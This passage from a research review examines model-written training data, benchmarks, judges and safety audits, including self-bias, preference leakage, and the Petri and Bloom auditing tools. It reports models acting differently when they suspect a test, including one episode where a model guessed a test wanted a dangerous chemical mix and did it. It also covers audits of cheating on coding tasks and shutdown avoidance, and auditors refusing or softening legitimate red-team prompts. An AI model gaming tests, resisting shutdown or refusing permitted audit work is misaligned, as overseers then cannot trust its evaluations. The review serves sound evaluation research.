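O'Brien and colleagues did not turn their filtered models into chat assistants, which developers now commonly do using model-written examples. Their harmless fine-tuning used WikiText and existing exam questions. They therefore didn't test whether later training on a capable generator's text would teach the models what the filter had kept out. In the simplest case, a generator that knows virology may include some of it in an answer about vaccines. The researchers have released both the filtered and unfiltered models, so others could run this test without paying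 for pretraining.

Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, is an example of how much model-written data can follow filtered pretraining. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company filtered harmful content from the pretraining data and recorded the source document of every stretch of tokens. The next stage used 850 billion tokens, 90% of them from new data. For this stage, pipelines of "many different open source models" cleaned and rewrote source material, solved tasks and checked the results. The report's description of the stage doesn't name those models or state how much of the data each one wrote.

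Reflection describes some of the later teachers in more detail. An earlier version of Beam wrote worked examples for coding and reasoning, and an unnamed open-weight model answered questions about long documents. Reflection then distilled two specialised versions of Beam, one trained for agent work and one for alignment, into the final model.

The earlier version of Beam is the more likely source of subliminal traits, because it probably shares much of its training with its successor. Filtered knowledge is more likely to come from the outside models, whose developers may not have filtered the same subjects. Reflection used several models so that no single one's "idiosyncrasies dominated" the data, and Draganov and colleagues' results suggest that such mixing weakens a generator's preferences. Mixing is much less effective against knowledge that all the generators share.

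## Benchmarks and judges that favour their own model family

After removing a capability, a developer has to test whether it is gone, and often uses a model to write the questions and grade the answers. A model can score higher on a benchmark it wrote or when it grades its own answers, an advantage called *self-bias*. The best measurements of self-bias come from translation, mathematics and chat, and only a few studies have looked for it in safety tests.

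### Models that write and grade their own translation test

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages that models know poorly: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the author of each text graded the translations. If $\theta_{i,j}$ is the average rank that model $j$'s benchmark gives model $i$, and there are $n$ models, the self-bias of model $i$ is

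$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_{i,j}$$

The table shows the average ranks. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative number means that a model ranks itself higher than the others rank it.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

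Each model ranked first on the benchmark it wrote. Claude ranked last on the other two. Its self-bias, which is its score on its own benchmark minus its mean score on the other two, is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550.

The researchers isolated the effect of writing the test by replacing the model judges with MetricX-QE, a translation metric unrelated to the three models. They used human-written texts from a public translation benchmark to isolate the effect of judging.

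| What the model did | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judged the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing the test and the bias from judging compound, but only Claude's results suggest that the two add up. Doing both jobs produced more bias than writing the test alone, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it produced less than judging alone. The comparison with judging alone is rough because that experiment used different texts.

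The measure also exaggerates self-bias somewhat, because a model that ranks itself higher ranks its rivals lower. Even a perfectly fair benchmark would seem to favour its author if the other two authors favoured themselves. Still, the three benchmarks have three different winners, so at most one can be right and at least two of the models must have favoured themselves.

Repetitive writing seems to cause part of the bias. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts were more like one another than like the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. Gemini got stuck repeating phrases in 22.3% of its texts, and it was slightly better than the other models at cleaning up the repetition when translating those texts.

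The researchers therefore kept only the 50 least similar texts from each set of 200. When the independent metric scored the translations, Gemini's self-bias was −0.170 on these texts, compared with −0.207 on a random 50. GPT-4.1's was −0.195 instead of −0.240, and Claude's, already small, disappeared. When the models also graded the translations, only Gemini's self-bias shrank much, from −0.342 to −0.250. GPT-4.1's stayed at about −0.26 and Claude's at about −0.6, because more varied texts don't correct the judge's own bias.

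Self-bias was usually smaller in English, the language of most safety tests. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, it stayed between −0.15 and 0.15. On English chat prompts, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's was −0.205, almost the same as its −0.218 in Bemba.

Newer models show the effect too. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 models by how well they judge pairs of conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote the first set of conversations, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote a second set from the same documents and instructions. On the second set, GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd, while the other models' ranks hardly moved. Only the writer had changed, so this is good evidence that writing a test gives a model an advantage on it.

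### Wrong answers in the answer key

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compared model-written tests with human-made ones, so they didn't have to treat the other models' rankings as the truth. Tests differ in difficulty, so they first divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of $K$ reference models on the same test. If $R(M\mid G)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ on a test written by $G$, its relative performance and self-bias are

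$$\tilde{R}(M\mid G) = \frac{R(M\mid G)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(M_k\mid G)}, \qquad \mathcal{B}(M) = \tilde{R}(M\mid M) - \tilde{R}(M\mid \text{human})$$

A model that is average on the human test and 10% above average on its own test has a self-bias of 0.1. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 when the human test was MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.058 when it was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of the models had probably seen questions from the human tests in training, which would raise their scores on those tests and make their self-bias look too small.

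Yuan and colleagues then estimated how much each of three sources contributed.

| Source of the bias | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the answer key | The model answered human-written questions, and its answers became the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject matter | OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the model's questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
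| Wording | The model reworded human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Errors in the answer key mattered most. A model that has learned something false writes it into the key, gives the same answer when it takes the test, and is marked correct. The three parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. The figures for subject matter are less certain than the others because o3-mini did the annotation instead of humans, and two of the seven models also came from OpenAI.

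The SILENCER method has several models write benchmarks. The models share their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and correct their answer keys after seeing the others' answers. These changes reduced self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the models' benchmarks into one reduced it to 0.022, and giving some benchmarks more weight than others reduced it to 0.014. Across all tasks and methods tested, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

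Most of the improvement therefore came from mixing authors. Mixing stops any one author from having a large advantage, but it can't correct an error or omission that all the authors share. The weighting could even make an omission worse, because a benchmark gets more weight when its results agree more closely with the combined results. If only one model covered a subject, its benchmark might lose weight for that reason.

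### Preference leakage from a teacher to its student

A judge can also favour a model that merely learned from one of its relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define three ways in which the model that generates training data can be related to the judge:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

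In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. They chose pretrained students without instruction training to avoid influence from other teachers. The three teachers then judged pairs of students on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

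Let $W_{ij}$ be the percentage of comparisons that the student of teacher $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

For example, GPT-4o chose its own Mistral student over Gemini's in 55.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, but Gemini chose GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% of comparisons with Gemini as the judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the gap between the two judges, which is 18.3 points here.

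The table gives the average score over the two benchmarks, including later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| The two teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

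Four of the six pairs show clear leakage. The score doesn't show which judge in a pair is biased, but a comparison with human ratings of 100 questions suggested that Gemini favoured its own students the most and Llama favoured its own the least.

Leakage was nearly as strong when the judge's answers reached the student only through another model. Li, Sun and colleagues trained a Mistral model on a judge's answers, had it write new answers, and trained a new student on those. The average leakage score was 19% to 22%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were closely related to the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when they were older models from the same family, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. So using one model both to write training data and to judge causes much more leakage than using two models from the same family.

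The score also depended on the training method. It was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from their choices, and 23.6% when the student trained on the teachers' own text. A target that learns to predict a retain set is trained by the second method.

Preference leakage is hard to detect because developers rarely publish where their training data came from, and judges did no better than chance when asked to identify their own students. But the students' text does carry traces of the teacher, since a small classifier trained to tell three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. Much of the signal is style, as the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style.

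On a separate set of human-labelled comparisons, telling the judge to be impartial did not change its bias. Correcting its verdicts with held-out human labels reduced the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points, but this requires people to label some answers first.

A more recent study, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), found no sign of preference leakage. It trained two small student models on Claude-written data for a dental hygiene coach. If a Claude judge favoured these students, its scores should have risen relative to a GPT judge's as the students trained on more of the data. No measure of quality showed this in both students. However, the smallest training set had 1,000 examples, which may have been enough for the students to pick up Claude's style.

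### Whether a judge's relatives are simply better

A judge might prefer its own family's answers because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ruled out much of this by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. They used four open-weight families, and no model judged its own text. If $P(j,c)$ is the support that a judge from family $j$ gives to answers from family $c$, the advantage for family $f$ is

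$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)$$

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other judges gave them 54.4% on average, an advantage of 7.6 points. The advantage was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Yi and 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human verdicts did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token to that judge, and the effect shrank by 61% once the researchers accounted for predictability.

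Precise criteria don't remove judges' bias toward their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failing answer when they had written it themselves. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies medical answers, attributes only about 8% of the bias to authors' names, so hiding the names helps little.

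The effect isn't universal. *PADMÉ* (2026) tests models that evaluate AI agents, including three that had also produced some of the agents' records. One was 9.1 points more accurate on its own records than on other models' records, but another was 15.7 points less accurate on its own. These gaps mostly matched differences in how hard the records were to judge.

### What studies of safety tests have measured

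Scores on safety tests depend heavily on how answers are scored. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) took five safety benchmarks and used all five scoring methods to grade answers to each benchmark's prompts. For a typical model, changing the scoring method changed the share of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did, although with 13 models the difference was barely significant. On one set of prompts, the unsafe share ranged from 12% to 97%.

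The scoring methods also use different instructions and scales, so these differences don't show favouritism between families. Three of the methods used the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and still gave 29%, 35% and 45% on that set of prompts. A developer who changes both the judge and its instructions can't tell which change affected the score.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, varied the models more systematically in a Norwegian safety test. The model under test influenced the score most, but the judge and the model that wrote the probing questions also affected it. The main analysis used only versions of Qwen3.5, so it can't show whether a judge from another family would have scored them differently.

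*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, combines three judges and gives Claude Opus 4.6 70% of the weight. The researchers chose the weights to match human ratings. Another Claude model, Claude Fable 5, had the lowest failure rate. On answers that parents had rated, the combined judge agreed with the parents about as well as the parents agreed with one another. This agreement supports the scores overall, but it doesn't show whether the judge was more lenient towards Claude's answers.

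*MHSafeEval* (2026), a mental-health test, checked for family bias directly by having a Gemini model judge the same answers as GPT-4o-mini. The two judges agreed on 60% of answers from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5, which the paper takes as evidence against self-bias. This is weak evidence because agreement was poor for every model, and agreement rates don't show which judge was more lenient.

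The clearest evidence of bias in a safety-related test comes from HealthBench, which grades medical advice against criteria written by people. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, and criteria about when to refer someone to emergency care were among the most affected. They measured this against a majority vote of five models, so the figure leaves out any error that most of the five shared.

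### One blind spot in three places

The greatest danger for capability removal is that the forget set, the test and the grader all miss the same knowledge. Suppose a model writes a forget set about a dangerous subject and leaves out one branch, so the target model keeps that knowledge. If a model from the same family writes the test and leaves out the same branch, the target passes. Even if an open-ended question draws out the knowledge, a grader from the same family may not recognise the answer as correct or dangerous.

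A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $p_F$ be the share of facts that the forget set omits, $p_T$ the share that the test omits, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two omissions. The share that both omit is

$$p_F\,p_T + \rho\sqrt{p_F(1-p_F)\,p_T(1-p_T)}$$

If the forget set and the test each omit 20% of the facts independently, 4% are missing from both. If they omit the same 20%, the test can't detect any of the gaps in the forget set.

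Researchers have measured parts of this chain separately. When Zhu and colleagues changed the writer of the biosecurity textbook, unlearning removed a different amount of knowledge, which they could detect because specialists had written the test. It is also well established, though mainly outside safety, that models score higher on tests they wrote and that judges favour their own model family.

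No study covered here has measured whether a model family leaves out the same material when it writes forget sets, writes tests and grades answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that a model has a conflict of interest when it judges a safety-filtered version of itself or a close relative, but does not measure the effect. A researcher could test the idea fairly easily by having Llama 3 write a biosecurity test for the model that unlearned from Llama 3's textbook. If that model scored much closer to chance on the new test than on WMDP, while the original model did well on both, this would show that Llama 3's test and textbook left out some of the same material.

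Self-bias can also make unlearning look less effective than it is. It inflates a model's score on an ordinary benchmark, and after unlearning, a higher score suggests that more knowledge remains. A test written by a model from the target's family could therefore cause a false alarm. False reassurance is more likely when the test omits questions or when a judge rates a harmful answer from a model in its own family as safe. Errors in the answer key can also cause false reassurance, because a target that still knows the correct answer is marked wrong.

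### Judges from other families

Pombal and colleagues found that taking a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. The quality of the judges contributed more to the improvement than their variety did.

Different families also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, they are worth

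$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of those items are probably ambiguous, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing families did not by itself make judges' errors independent.

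Nobody knows whether omissions from forget sets and tests are as strongly correlated as these errors. If they were, about 10% of the facts in the earlier example would be missing from both, which is better than 20% but much worse than the 4% expected if omissions were independent. A test written by a second model family is therefore a poor substitute for a human-written test like WMDP. If a full human-written test is too expensive, a specialist could list the branches of the subject, and the developer could check both the forget set and the test against that list.

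## Red-team prompts and audits written by models

An exam like WMDP measures a model's knowledge. Developers also need to test how a model behaves in conversations where it could do harm, and models now write many of those conversations too.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write questions meant to provoke a chatbot and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues used models to write whole tests. One of their collections covers 16 tendencies, such as seeking power, in about 24,500 multiple-choice questions. People wrote roughly a third of these. Models wrote the rest, and crowd workers checked a sample.

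### How Petri and Bloom run an audit

In newer tools, a model also plays the user and simulates the target's surroundings. Anthropic released one of these, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, describes an audit that works like this:

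1. A person writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of the situation to test, or picks one of more than 170 built-in seeds.
2. The auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It invents a user, writes the target's system prompt and makes up any tools the target can call.
3. The auditor plays the user. It also writes the results of tool calls, so if the target opens a file, the auditor invents the contents.
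4. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. By default, an audit lasts up to 30 turns.
5. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 scales and cites the messages behind each score.

People choose the subject, but one model writes nearly everything the target sees. In the documentation's example, Claude models serve as auditor and judge, and the target is GPT-5 mini. If the target were also a Claude model, this setup would risk the family bias described in the previous section.

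Bloom, a related tool, measures how often a particular behaviour occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, optionally, example transcripts. A model writes an explanation of what to look for, then a set of scenarios. The same model or another one plays the user and the tools in each scenario, and a judge scores the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did all of these jobs for the published benchmarks.

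Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models whose system prompts gave them odd habits. Bloom's scores separated nine of them from the unmodified models. The exception was the model prompted to promote itself, which the unmodified model did just as often. On 40 transcripts, Opus 4.1's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86.

Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is less suitable for questions with an objectively correct answer. After a capability removal, a Bloom audit could show whether the target model still tries to help with a dangerous request, but finding out whether the help is any good requires a knowledge test.

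### Prompts that cluster on typical cases

Different models write different tests from the same instructions. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant. When Opus 4.1 had no examples to follow in writing a test of whether models favour themselves, it settled on a looser kind of scenario that produced lower scores. Giving it a single example raised the scores.

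The choice of model to play the user can matter even more. One of the odd habits was to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. With the same scenarios and judge, the target with this habit and the unmodified target differed by about six points on a ten-point scale for most of the models that played the user, but by only one point when GPT-5 did. A developer who had used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the target barely had the habit.

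The 2022 test questions show how much a model's writing can differ from people's. On the power-seeking questions, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer 25% of the time when a person had written the question and 88% when a model had. Across all 16 tendencies, Haiku's average gap was 23 points. Using a newer model to write the questions reduced the gap to two or three points, but only when its prompts listed the subjects people had written about. The choice of subject therefore probably explains part of the gap. The human-written questions also contained mistakes, so they aren't necessarily better.

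In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared human-written and model-written prompts on medical advice and self-harm. They gave the prompts to four unnamed mainstream models, and another model rated the replies. A medical reply failed if it answered without any warning or disclaimer. A self-harm reply failed if the rater judged it harmful or risky, for example because it left out sources of help.

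Their own method, NodeSyn, is meant to base the prompts on real social problems. A model trained on 2,576 expert-written examples divides the subject into topics and narrower subtopics. Another model searches for published documents on each and extracts details for the prompts, such as the country and the group affected. The table gives the average failure rate across the four models.

| Source of the prompts | Medical advice | Self-harm |
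|---|---|---|
| People | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| A model with generic instructions | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| NodeSyn, two levels of topics | 24.9% | 13.8% |
| NodeSyn, three levels of topics | 29.8% | 16.5% |

The generic prompts found far fewer medical failures than the human-written ones. Rashid and colleagues suggest this is because the generic prompts were more explicit, while the human and NodeSyn prompts were often indirect. A developer who used only the generic set would have greatly underestimated these models' medical failures.

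The evidence that NodeSyn beats human writers is weaker. The human prompts came from existing datasets, and the self-harm set came from research on detecting suicidal thoughts in forum posts, so its writers weren't trying to expose weaknesses in a chatbot. The comparison between two and three levels is cleaner and shows that finer topics help a little. None of these figures measures coverage directly, because a set of prompts with a high failure rate could still miss a whole branch of the subject, as a model-written forget set can.

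The self-harm rates also depend on the rater. Three independent safety classifiers flagged between 0.6% and 4.2% of the replies to NodeSyn's most detailed prompts. Rashid and colleagues attribute the gap between these rates and the rater's to weak classifiers, and people who checked 700 of the rater's verdicts disagreed with fewer than 9% of them. But the rater also used a broad definition of failure, which probably explains some of the gap.

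### Scenarios that look like tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and artificial scenarios make tests easier to recognise. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. One way to measure it is to look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning, but this misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured it in a safety test for models that control robots. Each of the 11 tasks gives a harmless instruction in a scene with a hidden hazard. In one, the model must put whatever needs cooling into a fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is only for reagents. In four of the six settings, the model answers once, apart from replies to an operator who insists. In the other two "closed-loop" settings, it acts step by step and sees the result of each action.

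Among episodes with a hazard and visible reasoning, the reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones. Most of these episodes came from one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested suspicion and 39% of those where it didn't. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning suggested suspicion.

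These results don't show leakage from a generator. Alt adapted six of the tasks from published work, and credits Claude with helping with the code and the paper's text but not with writing the scenarios. The models may have suspected a test because of the hazards themselves. In early versions of SayDo, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks first.

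It's also unclear whether suspicion made DeepSeek safer. The model was much safer in single-turn settings, where suspicion was more common, and the comparison of 24% with 39% appears to combine all the settings. Suppose that suspicion had no effect at all, and that the model acted unsafely in 20% of single-turn episodes and 70% of closed-loop ones. There are twice as many single-turn episodes, so with suspicion rates of 19% and 6%, the unsafe shares with and without suspicion would be

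$$\frac{2(0.19)(0.20)+(0.06)(0.70)}{2(0.19)+0.06}\approx 27\%, \qquad \frac{2(0.81)(0.20)+(0.94)(0.70)}{2(0.81)+0.94}\approx 38\%$$

The 20% and 70% are invented to illustrate how the mix of settings alone could produce a difference close to the one Alt found. A fair comparison would use suspicious and unsuspicious episodes of the same task in the same setting.

Suspecting a test can also lead a model to act less safely. In one episode, DeepSeek identified the scene as a simulated test in its reasoning, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and then mixed bleach with hydrochloric acid.

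### Making audits more realistic

In a Petri audit, the auditor writes the whole scenario, so its habits can reveal to the target model that it is being tested. To address this, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. The researchers also edited the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places so that the auditor had less to invent, and making chances to misbehave less obvious.

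On Claude models, the classifier reduced the rate of stated suspicion by a median of 37.2%, and the edited seeds reduced it by 21.7%. Together they reduced it by 47.3%, close to the 51% expected if they worked independently. The classifier is off by default in the current version of Petri.

Rates of misbehaviour mostly stayed about the same, but several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the opportunity because it now came later and among routine material. A more realistic audit can therefore produce a lower score even when the model is no safer.

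Real material from deployed systems helps more in coding audits. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested this in five scenarios where a coding task could be completed only by cheating. A judge model was shown an audit transcript and a transcript of real use, and had to pick the real one. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it picked the audit, so 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. When the auditor could copy real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

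Real material made little difference when the situation itself looked like a test. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also tended to mistake real conversations about harmful subjects for tests, so even a perfect imitation of real use might score below 50% on those subjects.

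*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested two further methods. In critique refinement, a copy of the target criticises each message the auditor drafts, the auditor revises it, and another copy of the target picks the more realistic version. The main set-up runs four such chains at every turn, with two rounds of revision in each. DISH runs the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, which supplies the genuine system prompt and tools. The table shows the realism win rate before and after each method.

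| Target | Critique refinement, all scenarios | DISH, coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

In coding scenarios, the two methods together worked better than either alone for every target. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still pick out the audit in more than 90% of pairs after critique refinement. The measure is also partly circular, because the target criticises the drafts, chooses between them and then judges how realistic the finished audit is. Some of the gain could come from fitting the audit to what that model rates as realistic. A misaligned target could also use its feedback to leave itself clues.

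Critique refinement is expensive. An auditor can instead have 235 turns rather than 30, spread over several attempts, for a similar cost. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the worst of those attempts showed more misbehaviour than the refined audits but looked less realistic. They recommend the extra turns for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, and critique refinement when the main worry is that a model behaves differently when tested.

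Models have not consistently misbehaved more in more realistic audits. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Sonnet 3.7, an older model, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the difference was well within the uncertainty.

### Auditors that refuse

Developers usually build an auditor from a model trained to refuse harmful requests, but the auditor's job includes writing them. The auditor may refuse, or it may write a milder prompt than the seed specified. A milder prompt is harder to notice than a refusal because it looks like a normal test that the target passed.

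The designers of these tools have had to work around refusals. Bloom passes its explanation of the behaviour to every later stage, partly to prevent refusals. Zou and colleagues, as described earlier, used an "uncensored" model to write their harmful examples. Refusals aren't the only limit on these audits, since Meridian Labs also warns that companies may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests.

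No study covered here measures how much a model prone to refusing softens the prompts it writes. The closest evidence comes from Ahlqvist and colleagues, who left out 32 of Petri's 181 seeds, some because they triggered content filters. They don't say how many the filters blocked, but filters are most likely to block the most serious cases. A few transcripts also have no score because the judge refused to grade them.

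They saw refusals during critique refinement too. GPT-5.5's feedback often led the auditor away from the seed's purpose, so they tried Opus 4.8 as the critic in ten audits. These audits stayed closer to the seed, mainly because Opus 4.8 mentioned the seed's goal in 49% of its critiques, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. But Opus 4.8 also refused more often to comment on high-stakes messages, which left those messages less realistic. The most serious parts of an audit could therefore be the easiest to recognise as a test.

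In the same experiments, critique refinement made the audits less overt and more gradual for every target. Average misbehaviour scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score fell partly because it had been the most willing to comply with blunt harmful requests, which the refined audits no longer contained. This suggests that GPT-5.5 would look safer than it is if the auditor refused to write those requests.

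## OpenAI's goblin words and the tracing of model-written data

In late 2025, ChatGPT started mentioning goblins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a single reward used in training and describes how reused model outputs may have spread it. The case shows how one model's quirk can reach the next model, and which records a developer needs in order to find its source. The habit was harmless, easy to see, and unrelated to removing a capability, so no safety measure failed.

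### A reward that favoured creatures

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

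The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the words clustered in responses from the "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this setting, whose system prompt told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

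The prompt was only part of the explanation, because OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach the style. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers that contained creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

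The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI notes that reinforcement learning in one setting can change how a model writes in others. Developers often include a model's outputs in the examples for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to predict each example's text. This can strengthen the habit, because if the rewarded answers mention goblins, some of the examples will too, and a model trained on them will mention goblins even more often.

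Reused outputs are model-written data generated by an earlier model. The evidence that they spread the habit is suggestive. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", but OpenAI doesn't say how many it would normally expect or report training a copy of the model without those examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it may have trained with the faulty reward as well.

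OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. This was too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex's instructions to avoid mentioning creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction covers goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures, unless clearly relevant to the user's request.

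Good records let the researchers diagnose the problem by grouping responses by personality, comparing reward scores for the same task and searching the fine-tuning data. But users and staff noticed the problem first, and the search worked because the trait was a word. Even then, the researchers had to investigate further to find the other words, "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". If a generator leaves a branch of virology out of a forget set, investigators have no odd word to search for.

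### Recording the generator, prompt and filters

The most basic provenance practice is to record which model and version wrote each example, what prompt it followed and what the filters removed. No study covered here has tested whether keeping such records reduces leakage, so this is only a recommendation so far. The goblin investigation is the best argument for it, but it is a single case with no comparison.

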